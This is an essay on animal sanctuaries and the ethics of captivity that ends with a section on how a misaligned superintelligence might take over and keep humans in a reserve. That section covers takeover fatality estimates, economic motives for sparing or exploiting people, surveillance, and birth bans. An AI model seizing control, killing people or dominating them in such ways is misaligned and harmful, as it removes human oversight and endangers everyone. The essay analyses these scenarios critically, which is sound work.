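Disasters can also make a resident's freedom dangerous. Danielle Celermajer, an academic who runs a sanctuary in Australia, consulted the local authorities and planned carefully before the 2019 bushfires. She and her partner moved many animals to temporary refuges, but the fires still devastated the sanctuary and killed a pig called Katy. Katy's companion, Jimmy, survived but was traumatised.

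One difficulty was catching the residents. Celermajer had not trained them to obey people, because she wanted them to come and go as they pleased. When the fires approached, she did not have enough trucks, and the donkeys resisted capture. She eventually felt that she had lost their trust because of the struggle.

Keepers could reduce this risk by feeding animals in a catching pen or a parked trailer every few weeks, so that they get used to going in. This restricts their freedom somewhat, but far less than a roof over the yard would, because they can walk out after eating. It also gives a timid donkey a better chance of leaving without a struggle. The practice would help with vet visits too, so it would be worthwhile even without a fire.

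Floods can leave a sanctuary short of feed even if the water never reaches its animals. When floods in British Columbia killed more than 600,000 farmed animals in 2021, feed and bedding ran short and suppliers gave priority to farms. For Happy Herd Farm Sanctuary, the price of hay rose from 5 to as much as 25 Canadian dollars a bale. If that price had lasted all winter, a cow who needs 120 bales would have cost 3,000 dollars to feed instead of 600. The sanctuary could not get the disaster relief available to farmers, even though disease rules treat sanctuaries and farms alike. Keepers can store extra hay in autumn if they have a dry barn and enough money to buy it early.

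Bird flu restrictions prevented the region's sanctuaries from taking in birds. The province's four sanctuaries then stopped admitting other animals too, because they feared they could not look after the ones they had. Some farm animals who had escaped the flood were left with nowhere to go.

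## Whether sanctuaries respect animals or keep them in kind captivity

Sanctuary keepers routinely lock gates, sterilise rams and decide which animals live together. Unlike floods or cull orders, these restrictions are the keepers' responsibility. Philosophers and keepers disagree about whether these animals are members of a community or well-fed prisoners, and some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who run sanctuaries.

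### A keeper's case against keepers

Miriam Jones, a co-founder of VINE, calls many sanctuary decisions "extremely problematic". She argues that it is normally wrong to confine someone, dictate her routine or operate on her against her will. Sanctuaries routinely do all three, so in her view their residents do not live on their own terms, even if they can make small choices. She concludes that ethical keepers should find their own decisions deeply troubling. She does not conclude that sanctuaries should close, presumably because the residents would then be worse off.

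The best reply to Jones is that her list of impositions is too broad. A keeper who force-feeds a sick hen for three days is acting much like a parent who gives medicine to a feverish toddler, and neither has much reason to feel troubled. A keeper who castrates a healthy ram to save space has more reason to be. Jones's argument does show that a keeper needs a reason for each restriction, but a keeper's unease helps the residents only if it makes her look for alternatives.

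### Whether freedom matters apart from welfare

Alasdair Cochrane argues in a 2009 article, which Lori Gruen quotes in her essay for the National Humanities Center, that freedom matters for its own sake only to those who can plan a life of their own, and he denies that most animals can. On this view, confining these animals harms them only if it makes them suffer or deprives them of something they would enjoy, so a sanctuary does nothing wrong by confining contented residents.

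Gruen rejects the first premise. She thinks an animal can be autonomous without a life plan, as long as she follows her own wants and not ones that others impose. Animals save food and tools for later, make and break alliances, and deceive their rivals. Members of the same group eat different things and choose different companions. Gruen concludes that freedom to make such choices is valuable in itself, whether or not captivity causes pain.

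Her examples show that animals direct their own lives, but not that doing so matters apart from its results. Imagine two sheep who spend ten years in identical fields, one with a locked gate and the other with an unlocked gate. Neither sheep ever tries to open hers. Gruen seems committed to saying that the sheep behind the locked gate has lost something. Cochrane would say their lives were equally good, which is more plausible because the sheep never finds out that the gate is locked, whereas a human prisoner would mind learning that the door was.

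Real keepers can't know that a sheep will never try to leave. They also can't promise that the next keeper will be as kind, and a sheep who cannot leave depends entirely on whoever takes over. So Cochrane's own view gives keepers strong reasons to leave gates open where they safely can.

A sociologist who commented on Gruen's essay objects that outside forces shape everyone's wants, so nobody has an "autonomous" self that existed before control. This is especially true of sheep, whose docility is partly the result of breeding. But Gruen accepts that nobody is completely free of constraints, and we can still distinguish a sheep who prefers to stay with the flock from one who is behind a bolted gate.

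Pierce and Bekoff, in *Incarcerating Animals and Egregious Losses of Freedoms*, go further than Gruen and deny that good captivity exists. They note that the "Five Freedoms", a widely used welfare standard, cover hunger, discomfort, pain, fear and normal behaviour but not the freedom to leave. They also distinguish harm caused by bad conditions from harm caused by captivity itself. They say that a snake suffers if her tank is too short for her to stretch out, but that captivity also harms her in a tank of adequate size.

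This distinction is useful, but the evidence offered for the second kind of harm is thin for farmed animals. Polar bears pace in zoos, and sows in gestation crates chew with nothing in their mouths, but these animals lack space and things to do as well as the freedom to leave. To show that captivity itself harms cows, researchers would need to study cows who have woods, companions and good food but cannot leave. VINE's upper herd comes fairly close to these conditions, and the published accounts of it don't mention cows pacing or chewing the fence.

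### Dignity

Gruen also argues that captivity can violate an animal's dignity without causing obvious suffering. Her example, from the philosopher Suzanne Cataldi, is a bear at the Moscow Circus who walked on her hind legs in a frilly apron, pushing a toy pram. Gruen says people respect an animal's dignity when they treat her behaviour as meaningful to her and recognise that her life is hers to live. They violate it when they make her look ridiculous, or stop her from doing something harmless because they find it disgusting.

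By this standard, a sanctuary shouldn't dress a goat in a Halloween costume for a fundraising photograph, but it may put a coat on her in winter. A sceptic would reply that the goat doesn't know anyone is laughing, which makes it hard to say that the joke harms her. But staff who see her as a joke may take her less seriously when she refuses to enter the barn.

Gruen recommends that people stop breeding captive animals and reduce the indignities of those who remain. She doesn't demand the release of every captive, since some would die. Most sanctuaries already don't breed their animals. Reducing indignities requires very little, because it mostly involves leaving animals alone.

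### What rescue cannot repair

The philosopher Karen Emmerman denies that sanctuary is full restitution for the wrongs residents suffered before they arrived, and worries that supporters may think it is. In her view, people who wrong someone owe them repair, but a sanctuary cannot give a cow back the calves a dairy took from her, or give a broiler chicken a healthy body. It also keeps its residents confined, even though confinement was part of the original wrong.

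A sanctuary keeper might reply that she didn't commit the wrong and that no repair is ever complete. Compensation for a wrongful conviction doesn't return the years in prison, but it is still worth paying. This is a fair defence of sanctuaries, but it doesn't address the worry that supporters may see a contented cow and feel that everything has turned out well.

Emmerman's argument also affects the standard of care. If people owe the hen something, comparing her new life with a battery cage sets the standard far too low, whereas almost any improvement on the cage would be generous if sanctuary were only a gift. Donaldson and Kymlicka list "You should see what we rescued them from" among the excuses that carers make for restricting residents. But the people who farmed the hen and bought her eggs owe her the most, and most of them pay nothing towards her care.

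### Dependence as the wrong

Gary Francione, an American legal scholar, argues that the main problem for domesticated animals is their dependence on humans, which better care cannot remove. They rely on people for almost everything, including when they eat and whether they go out, and breeders made them compliant and dependent so that people could use them. This dependence leaves them permanently vulnerable, so he thinks people should look after the domesticated animals alive now and bring no more into existence. On this view, a sanctuary should care for the last generations, and it would be a success if it eventually had no animals left.

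Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014), in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, reply that an unjust relationship can be corrected without ending it. They argue that justice requires a society that brought people in as slaves or indentured labourers to accept them as full members, and that domesticated animals should likewise become co-citizens. The animals would have rights to residence, health care, safe work and retirement, and some duties, such as learning not to bite.

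Kymlicka and Donaldson illustrate this with Bill and Lou, two oxen who ploughed the fields at Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. When Lou injured his leg, Bill would not work with a new partner. The college decided to kill both and serve them as hamburgers in its cafeteria. A nearby sanctuary offered to take them for free, but the college refused because the oxen would go on eating and emitting greenhouse gases without doing any work. Many animal rights advocates thought the oxen should never have worked. Kymlicka and Donaldson think both sides missed a third possibility, in which the oxen did work that suited them and then retired.

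The comparison with slavery is limited because freed slaves did not need masters, whereas a freed sheep still needs a shearer. But dependence can't be wrong in itself, since every child is dependent and some adults are dependent for life. Francione could answer that nobody deliberately breeds children to be helpless, and that a lamb who is never conceived suffers no injustice. Both points are sound, and they make his conclusion compelling for broilers, whose bodies fail early. His case is much weaker for hardy animals such as the turkeys near Kingston, who needed little from people and could leave. He also can't treat preventing births as harmless, because some living animals want young.

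### A duty to make friends

Francione hopes that domesticated animals will eventually disappear from human society. Scotton (2017), in *Duties to Socialise with Domesticated Animals*, argues instead that people should spend more time with them. Domesticated animals already live under human rules, and he thinks a just society would need people who know and care about them to speak up for their interests. He considers friendship an indispensable source of that concern. Since people can't form friendships at will, Scotton concludes that they have a duty to make reasonable efforts to put themselves in situations where friendships might develop, especially with farmed animals.

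Scotton limits this duty in several ways. An animal's need for her own companions, play and solitude comes first. People with phobias may be exempt, and the duty doesn't extend to wild animals. Animals must also be free to ignore people, because we can tell that a goat wants our company only if she has plenty of other things to do. He recommends sanctuaries as the best place to start, preferably with long stays instead of day trips.

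Friendship may support justice less than Scotton's argument requires. He cites research finding that people object about as much to experiments on other animals as to experiments on species they keep as pets, which suggests that affection for pets has little effect on people's views of experiments. He also accepts that some farmers are fond of the animals they slaughter. He says that neither friend should presume authority over the other, which is difficult when one controls whether the other can leave. A volunteer who visits weekly might come closer to this ideal than the keeper does.

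Sanctuaries also have far too few residents for everyone to befriend one. If one American in a hundred took up the duty, and we again generously assume 100,000 residents worldwide, each resident would have 34 would-be friends. Scotton describes the duty as imperfect, meaning that people have some choice in how they fulfil it, so he can accept that most of them would have to do something else. This is probably better for residents such as the pig Valkyrie, who hides from visitors.

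### How care can hide control

Donaldson and Kymlicka base their most developed criticism on their comparison of sanctuaries with Goffman's total institutions. In 1961, Goffman had in mind places such as asylums and prisons, but researchers have since applied his idea to places people enter voluntarily, such as homeless shelters, women's refuges and retirement homes.

These researchers find that such sanctuaries can be fairly good at providing food, shelter and health care, but tend to control every part of residents' lives. Staff design routines partly for their own convenience and legal protection, and residents have few ways to object. Most staff are not cruel, but because they correctly see themselves as helping, they find it hard to notice when they are also taking away a resident's freedom. Urgent needs also crowd out other claims. A keeper with three sick hens is unlikely to stop and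 consider whether the pigs would prefer a different field.

Carers also tend to want safety for others that they would not accept for themselves. Donaldson and Kymlicka warn that, over time, carers come to expect less for the people or animals in their care. They may say that a resident wouldn't want more freedom anyway, that it is too risky, or that it is a luxury that must wait until conditions improve. Any of these may be true in a particular case, but a carer who can use all of them will always have a reason to deny residents more freedom.

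Donaldson and Kymlicka conclude that a sanctuary, as a permanent home, cannot be run like an emergency shelter and that its residents need a share in decisions about how they live. A women's refuge, for example, may need strict rules about visitors and keys because a violent partner could arrive at any moment, and permanent staff have to make many of the rules because the residents change frequently. Living under these rules can be humiliating, but it ends when the woman moves out. A sheep never moves out of a sanctuary, so a rule that would restrict a woman for three months may restrict the sheep for ten years.

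The comparison with Goffman's institutions is inexact. Asylums separated people from jobs, families and homes to which many wanted to return, while most sanctuary residents come from places far worse. Sanctuaries also give names to animals who had only ear tags. A sheep doesn't mind sleeping, eating and meeting her friends in one place, though a person might. The warning about power is the part of the comparison that applies best, because sheep are even less able than asylum patients to complain.

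### Botton Village

Donaldson and Kymlicka's alternative model is Botton Village in North Yorkshire, founded in 1955 as part of the Camphill movement. They describe a community of about 280 people, of whom 150 had intellectual disabilities. The others were "co-workers" rather than paid carers, and shared their homes, meals and work with the disabled residents. Everyone could work on the farms or in the workshops, and disabled residents helped make decisions.

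Most of the evidence for Botton comes from Randell and Cumella's *People with an intellectual disability living in an intentional community*. They interviewed 15 residents, using signs, pictures and symbols where necessary. All but one had jobs, almost all liked their work, and all but two had a network of friends. They felt secure, though they had lost some privacy. Most had lived at Botton for a long time, so the sample probably underrepresents people who disliked it and left.

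*Shared-Life Communities for People with a Learning Disability* (Cumella, 2015) reviews a 1990s comparison of 86 people in village communities, 133 in housing on former hospital sites and 281 in ordinary houses scattered in the general community. Researchers asked managers about rigid routines and similar practices to measure how closely each place resembled a total institution. The hospital sites resembled one more than the villages and scattered houses did, and they did worse on individual choice. Villages had the lowest risk of accidents and assault, while people in scattered houses had more contact with non-disabled people. The researchers chose places with a good reputation, so ordinary villages may do worse.

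Botton prided itself on equality, but it later failed to give residents choices that most adults take for granted. In 2011 inspectors failed it in four of nine categories, according to Church Times' *Legal battle over changes to a disabled charity’s ethos* (2015). They criticised its handling of medicines and its protection against abuse. NNA News quotes their finding that residents were "not enabled to make decisions about their own care and support". CQC's *Camphill Village Trust* (2023), the English care regulator's collected inspection reports on Botton, mentions residents who were disappointed that they couldn't watch the World Cup on their own televisions.

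The charity that ran Botton brought in outside managers and later decided to make co-workers employees, partly because the tax authority already considered them employees. Many co-workers thought this would destroy the shared life. Civil Society's *High Court intervenes in row between charity and learning-disabled beneficiaries* reports that three disabled residents went to court and a judge temporarily halted some of the changes. In April 2015 the High Court rejected a claim that the changes breached residents' right to private and family life. By 2017 all the care staff were employees. Some former co-workers continued to share their homes with disabled people through a separate, regulated scheme, according to Esk Valley Camphill Community's *New Shared Lives and Camphill partnership launches in North Yorkshire*.

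Employing paid staff didn't settle the question of control either. In 2023 inspectors found that staff were kind and residents felt safe, but they rated the service "requires improvement", partly because it had breached the law on decisions for people who may lack mental capacity. Outside inspectors have therefore found problems with how Botton handled residents' choices under both unpaid companions and paid staff.

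Donaldson and Kymlicka described the village as it was before these changes. It remains a good example of how much people can gain from work, friends and security, but it doesn't support the idea that good intentions can protect a community's members without outside checks. *Institutional contexts structure wellbeing-relevant psychosocial opportunities in residential disability services*, a study of Romanian services, similarly found that small homes near shops and transport did little for residents if the gates were locked or staff accompanied them everywhere.

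### How far the disability comparison holds

The comparison with Botton is between institutions, not between disabled people and animals. It still needs care, because people have often excused cruelty to disabled people by likening them to animals.

The village evidence also comes from people whose situation is very different from a cow's. Village residents were the least disabled group in the 1990s comparison, with a tenth frequently incontinent, compared with 29% on the hospital sites. Botton's residents could say in an interview that they liked weaving, and some could instruct a lawyer. A cow can do neither, so her keeper can much more easily misunderstand her.

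Sanctuaries also have far fewer people to do the interpreting. Botton had about 130 non-disabled people for 150 disabled residents, while the sanctuary in the earlier cost example had two full-time staff for 150 animals. Even if each animal needed only a tenth as much attention as a disabled villager, that sanctuary would need about 13 people. Volunteers might be some of them, but Botton's residents probably got to know their companions so well partly because the two groups were nearly equal in number.

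Part of the comparison between sanctuary animals and disabled people holds even when those receiving care can't speak and staff are few. A man who spends forty years on a locked ward looks very much like a captive, whether or not he could feed himself outside, although Gruen leaves people with severe cognitive disabilities out of her definition of captivity. The disability movement insists that his need for help doesn't cancel his claim to influence how he lives. If that is right, a keeper can't justify every restriction on a broiler chicken by pointing out that the bird needs care.

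### When freer residents get hurt

One objection to giving animals more freedom is that they will be hurt more often. Chickens who relearn how to roost in trees, for example, may refuse to come down at night. Donaldson and Kymlicka would rather reduce such risks than eliminate them by leaving animals with empty lives. The villages offer some support, since their residents had considerable choice and the lowest risk of accidents and assault. But those residents were also the least disabled, which may partly explain their safety.

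Whether letting a hen roam is worth the danger depends heavily on how much it raises her risk of being killed by a predator. Suppose she has five years left if she stays in a secure yard. If roaming adds a 5% chance each year that a predator kills her, she can expect to live about 4.4 years, and her days would need to be roughly 13% better to make up for the lost time. If the added risk is 20% a year, she can expect only about three years, and her days would need to be 65% better. This calculation leaves out the pain and terror of a fox attack, but it suggests that letting her roam could be reasonable at the lower risk and hard to defend at the higher one. Sanctuaries don't publish predation rates, so outsiders can't tell which case is more typical.

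A keeper should also be more cautious about accepting danger for a hen than for herself. If the keeper leaves the coop open, the hen suffers the consequences of a decision she didn't make. The same is true if the keeper confines her to a dull yard for five years, so caution can't always mean locking her in.

### Which restrictions would disappear

Much of the dispute depends on whether sanctuaries could treat residents differently. One way to find out is to sort restrictions by cause and imagine a world in which nobody farms animals, neighbours are friendly and sanctuaries have enough money.

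| Cause | Typical restrictions | In a kinder, richer world |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce money and space | Small fields; refusing all births to save places | Mostly gone |
| A hostile society | Fences against hunters and pounds; cull orders that protect farms | Mostly gone, though roads and crops would remain |
| Damaged bodies | Rationed food; implants; aviaries for birds who cannot survive outside | Fewer, as breeds with severe problems died out |
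| Ignorance of what residents want | Grouping animals by species without testing their preferences | Fewer, but never gone |
| The keeper's own values | Bans on useful work; birth bans meant to end domestication | Gone only if keepers changed their minds |

Most restrictions have more than one reason behind them. A total ban on births may save places for rescued animals, spare ewes from dangerous pregnancies and satisfy a keeper who wants domesticated sheep to die out. In the kinder world, no rescued animals would need those places and sheep could be healthier. But a flock that grew by 10% a year would be almost seven times as large after twenty years, so even the richest keeper would eventually have to limit births, though she could allow many more than sanctuaries do now.

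Some other restrictions would also be unnecessary in better surroundings, while others would remain. With friendlier neighbours and quieter roads, VINE's staff could probably have let the cow Faith stay outside the fence and finish her ferns. But the rooster Baldy would still have to sleep somewhere safe from foxes, some roosters would still fight, and a sheep with cancer would still need an operation she couldn't understand.

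These remaining restrictions are part of custody itself. Someone has to limit births, separate animals that fight, treat the sick and protect animals from dangers they don't recognise. Parents do several of these things for small children, so such restrictions alone don't make custody wrong. But custody also gives the keeper the power to decide which restrictions are necessary, and greater wealth would not remove that power. Even in the kinder world, the keeper could still misread a cow or prefer a tidy field, and the cow could not choose another keeper.

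The keeper's own values are the hardest cause to identify, because she may sincerely describe them as necessities. Suppose a bequest doubles a sanctuary's land. If the keeper gives the existing pigs twice as much room, lack of space was probably why they were crowded. If she fills the new fields with rescued pigs at the old density, the crowding also comes from her commitment to saving as many animals as possible. She may well be right to save them, since the alternative is often slaughter. But as long as farms supply more animals than sanctuaries can take, a keeper with this commitment will be short of space however much land she has.

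## What sanctuaries suggest about humans kept by an AI

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) imagine an AI that keeps people and has far more land and money than any sanctuary. In their scenario, a company builds a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human, and it turns out to be misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. It takes control of the world but keeps some people alive. A human reserve is any place or arrangement in which a far more powerful AI keeps humans alive under its control, whether a sealed city or most of the Earth.

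*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky as saying in 1970 that, if we were lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. In one, "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

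Some people who build AI take the danger seriously. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His estimate was for extinction, though, not for a future in which an AI keeps humans in a reserve.

### Whether anyone would survive

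In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives estimates that he calls low-effort and very speculative. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%.

Greenblatt thinks an AI with no reason to spare people would kill them all, probably as a by-product of industry, for example by boiling the oceans. But moving everyone into shelters would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and so lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a very slight wish to keep people alive might therefore be enough. He thinks it 85% likely that the AI would have such a wish, either because it cares a little or because others, such as aliens it meets later, would reward it for sparing people. He allows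 a 20% chance that a slight wish would not be enough, perhaps because several AIs were racing one another. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that the AI would have such a wish and that it would be enough.

After some adjustments, he puts the chance of extinction through industrial growth at 15%. He adds about 4% for an AI that actively wants people dead and 5% for killing during the takeover, which brings the total to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about 25 percentage points to the expected share of people killed.

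Whether an AI would keep humans depends largely on whether it thinks in shares or in totals. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on what humanity might keep after losing control, puts the number of galaxies within reach at about four billion, so even a billionth would be four galaxies. An AI that devotes a small share of its resources to each thing it values could easily keep people, but one that considers what else it could do with four galaxies might decide not to. Greenblatt expects something closer to the first kind. He asks a sceptical commenter whether humans in control of the future would wipe out aliens who only wanted to go on living on their own planet.

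Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much more pessimistic. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he argues that an indifferent AI would burn the biosphere for energy or block out the sun. It would also have a reason to kill people deliberately, since a species that had built one superintelligence might build another. People keep cows, he says, because nobody can yet turn a cow's matter into something more useful than a cow. Most of the horses that people kept after cars replaced them were kept because people like horses. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, a page on the book's website, adds that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. For an AI to keep humans, it would have to find them useful or like them, and Soares doubts that it would.

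In a reply to Greenblatt, Soares says that a rogue superintelligence would at best reduce humanity to "something like zoo animals". He also doubts that an AI with some liking for people would keep the people who already exist. Humans who protect a wilderness might also change it to suit their values, for example to stop wild animals suffering. An AI might change humanity in the same way until only a facsimile was left, which Soares counts as killing us. AI 2027, a fictional forecast published in 2025, gives an example in its ending, where the AI has killed everyone and keeps engineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves", who sit in offices and approve of everything it does.

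People already keep other species in something like the way an AI might keep humans. The red junglefowl's descendants are among the most numerous birds on Earth, but many of them are broilers who can barely carry their own weight, so their numbers are a poor measure of how well the species has fared under humans.

*John Clark Levin's Shortform* disputes Greenblatt's middling figures. Levin argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and would either stop the AI early or provoke it into exterminating them. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people and a 29% chance of either extinction or a tiny fraction surviving in "zoo-like conditions", which leaves 8% for anything in between. His figures imply that about 89% of people die if there is a takeover. He doesn't estimate the chances of extinction and zoo-like survival separately, presumably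 because the two are almost equally bad for the people who die.

### An AI that profits from people

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives a more selfish reason for sparing humans. The paper describes an AI that cares nothing for people but wants the zinc they produce. People can neither punish it nor escape. If the AI steals everything, it gets a large haul at first, but people then have little reason to work, so it gets only a small amount in each later period. If it takes a moderate tax instead, people keep producing and it can collect the tax every period.

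Whether the AI taxes or steals depends on its patience, which Thompson represents with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. This is the value today of one unit of zinc in the next period. Taking a tax of T every period is worth T/(1 − δ), while stealing S now and s in each later period is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. If the first haul is 100, the tax 30 and the later hauls 10, the AI will tax as long as δ is at least about 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and concludes that it would behave like a "rational autocrat".

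The algebra is sound, but it leaves out the possibility of replacing the workers. If machines on the same land would yield 40 per period, the AI would clear the people off, however patient it was. Thompson replies that people would keep a comparative advantage, because the AI could leave mining to them and work on harder problems. But horses presumably had a comparative advantage over lorries at something, and lorries still replaced them. Comparative advantage means that the AI could gain by trading with people who are already there, but it doesn't guarantee that their work would be worth more than the land, food and energy they use.

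*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that AI's self-interest would protect people for long. In its model, AI at first depends on humans to restore it after shocks, so it benefits from helping them. This benefit shrinks as AI becomes less dependent on humans. Some helpful behaviour may persist, but not necessarily enough to stop the human population from declining.

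### Three motives for keeping people

In these pieces, Greenblatt, Soares, Levin and Thompson write about shelters, horses, zoos, autocrats and slave-owners, but do not mention farmed animal sanctuaries. Some of them might reject the comparison with sanctuaries. It is useful mainly for distinguishing between the different motives an AI might have for keeping humans alive.

| Keeper's motive | Closest existing custody | Births | An old or sick resident |
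|---|---|---|---|
| Care for individuals | Sanctuary | Keeper usually prevents them | Keeper treats her until she dies |
| Interest in specimens | Zoo | Keeper plans them to continue the type | Keeper can replace her |
| Profit | Farm | Keeper wants them while they pay | Keeper loses money on her |

An AI that cared about individuals would want each person to have a good life, including those who were no use to it. An AI interested in specimens might need only a few thousand people, or none. In AI 2027, the AI kills everyone and stores brain scans and genomes in a memory bank. The aliens in Greenblatt's argument might pay for humans out of sympathy or because they wanted some for a collection.

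Thompson's AI resembles a farmer. He says that even as a slave-owner it would provide food, health care and education if that raised output, and would avoid pointless cruelty. Well-run dairy farms also provide food and health care, yet few dairy cows grow old. A farmer who thinks decades ahead has good reason to look after the herd, but not to keep an old cow. Thompson's argument likewise gives the AI a reason to protect human production, but not to support a retired miner, who would have to rely on other people to feed him from what the AI left them.

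*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI is unlikely to keep humans the way people keep farmed animals. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of people extracting something from them, and a mature superintelligence would need nothing from us. That makes cruelty seem less likely, but it also removes Thompson's reason for keeping anybody. The essay relies instead on the AI caring about us slightly, much as people probably wouldn't want a civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out if saving it took almost nothing.

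The residents of a reserve might find it hard to tell from good treatment which kind of keeper they had. A calf on a farm and a calf at a sanctuary both get hay and visits from the vet, and the difference becomes obvious only when the farm calf stops being profitable. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a human version, in which the survivors of a war live pleasantly under AIs that run companies and supply them with entertainment. The AIs quietly build an economy that doesn't need people, then use the survivors as raw material.

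### Whether sanctuaries are grounds for hope

Sanctuaries show that a powerful species can include individuals who protect weaker animals at their own expense and get no meat, milk or labour in return. But sanctuaries have room for perhaps one animal for every million that people kill in a year. If an AI spared people at that rate, about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion would live.

That figure is probably too pessimistic, because an AI would have to give up much less to spare humans than people would to save farmed animals. If 500 sanctuaries each spent $500,000 a year, they would together spend $250 million, or about two millionths of the world's income. That is about two thousand times the share that Greenblatt thinks an AI would need to give up to spare everyone. People save so few farmed animals partly because saving them all would mean giving up meat, milk and eggs. An AI no kinder than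 we are might save most humans because it could do so without giving up anything it would miss.

People also neglect animals even when treating them well would cost little. Farmers often castrate lambs without pain relief, although a dose is cheap. One reason is competition, since a farmer who spends more per lamb than her neighbours earns less. AIs competing for resources would be under similar pressure, and Greenblatt lists such competition as one of his exceptions. He also says that human organisations rarely do well at tiny, cheap aims unrelated to their main business.

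Farms are a better test of slight caring than sanctuaries are. Most people who eat chicken would probably rather the bird hadn't suffered, but they buy it anyway, so the result for the chicken is much the same as if they didn't care at all. Sanctuaries exist because a few people care a great deal. If there are 500 sanctuaries, that is one for every 16 million people. In a large and varied society, somebody will want to rescue hens, and others will mostly leave that person alone. But if a single AI takes over, there may be no such minority to start a sanctuary. If many AIs share power, one of them might want to start one, but the others would have to leave it enough room to do so.

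*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) points to a more encouraging precedent in the vast areas that even selfish humans set aside for conservation. Nature reserves protect far more animals than sanctuaries do, and most of those animals run their own lives. But a reserve manager usually wants to preserve a population or a landscape, and may shoot deer to protect the trees. An AI that kept humans in a well-managed reserve could likewise kill some of them to preserve the whole.

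All this evidence is about care given by one species. Humans evolved to look after babies, and they seem to extend some of that tenderness to calves. An AI would have no such history. It might learn something similar from human writing, but that writing also often treats calves as food.

### Whether a sanctuary is the best to hope for

Sanctuaries restrict animals with fences, forced surgery and locked coops, often because of scarce money, hostile neighbours, damaged bodies or ignorance of what the animals want. A very rich and knowledgeable keeper could remove those causes, so humans kept by an AI might live with fewer restrictions. An AI could give people as much room as it liked, cure diseases that human doctors can't, and ask people what they wanted.

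*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* therefore expects that people could live extremely well on what an AI would regard as scraps. The limits would come from the size of their allowance. People could not grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge, and in the very distant future a civilisation with few resources would have to shrink or end sooner. These are real losses, but they are smaller than those of a pig at even the most generous sanctuary.

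An AI keeper's own values would still shape how it treated humans, however many resources it had. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI* imagines a Garden of Eden for everybody, "or at least all 'good' humans", but the AI would decide who is good. It might also sincerely believe that people are better off without alcohol, religion or dangerous sports. Since it would know a great deal about health and happiness, its paternalism would be harder to argue with than a sanctuary keeper's.

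A reserve might also need to restrict people in a way that no sanctuary needs to restrict its animals, because humans might build a rival superintelligence. That risk is one of Soares's reasons for expecting an AI to kill them. A commenter on his post replies that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, using few resources compared with feeding that person. If so, the AI wouldn't need to kill anyone for its own safety, but people would live under constant surveillance and probably couldn't study computing. Such a reserve could be far more comfortable than VINE but allow much less privacy.

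The keeper's power would also remain. Sparrow uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination, under which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to answer to the other's interests or opinions, whether or not it does so. A kind AI would still dominate people, as a kind owner dominates a dog. Sparrow thinks people would know this and try to please the AI in case its mood changed.

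Sparrow's argument is stronger for humans than it would be for sheep, because humans would know they could not leave. Alasdair Cochrane and Lori Gruen disagree about whether well-kept sheep lose anything by being captive, but both would say that well-kept humans do.

Sparrow maintains that people would be unfree under an AI that could harm them whenever it wanted to, even if it were guaranteed never to want to, though he admits that this case stretches his theory. If the guarantee were perfect, this would be a fairly weak objection to the arrangement. But nobody in the reserve could verify the guarantee, and people would have to raise their children without knowing whether it would hold.

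### A reserve without births

Sanctuaries have a standard policy of preventing births, and they can carry on because farms keep supplying more animals. If an AI kept humans under the same policy, humanity could die out even if the AI were kind, because there would be no outside supply of people.

Suppose 10,000 people live in a reserve, with ages spread evenly from newborn to 80, and everyone dies at 80. If births stop, the last resident dies 80 years later. But after only 50 years, the youngest woman would be 50. The 3,750 people still alive might be in excellent health, but they could have no more children without stored eggs or some other technology.

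Writers on AI takeover disagree about what to call this outcome. Greenblatt counts a takeover as extinction if it causes every human to be dead within 300 years, unless people freely and knowingly choose to die out. A ban on births would therefore count. A commenter on Soares's post estimates how many people an AI would kill but excludes cases where everyone lives a normal lifespan and civilisation then ends, so by that standard the AI in the example has killed nobody.

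Sanctuaries' main argument for banning births is that they take places from animals outside. During a takeover, a baby might likewise take a place in the reserve from someone still outside, but the argument would fail once nobody was left outside. An AI with limited room would then have a reason to cap births, but not to ban them. In the example, 125 births a year would keep the population steady. The AI could explain this to people and let them decide among themselves who has children, which keepers can't do with sheep. If the AI also stopped people ageing, there would be room for far fewer births, but the population would no longer die out without them.

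An AI might still ban human births on the grounds that it is wrong to bring permanently dependent beings into existence, which is Gary Francione's argument for letting domesticated animals die out. Many people who find this argument persuasive for broiler chickens would be appalled if an AI applied it to them. They could consistently reply that humans aren't bred to be helpless and could look after themselves if the AI withdrew. But this reply would get weaker if each generation knew less about how to farm or run a power station.

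Allowing births is also dangerous if the AI chooses the parents. Breeders made sheep docile by choosing which ones had lambs, and an AI that favoured contented, obedient people could slowly produce Soares's facsimile without killing or operating on anyone. A zookeeper or farmer would have more reason to do this than a keeper who cared about individuals, but even a kind keeper might prefer residents who were easy to please. People in a reserve would therefore need to be allowed to have children and to decide for themselves who has them.

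### Residents who can speak and refuse

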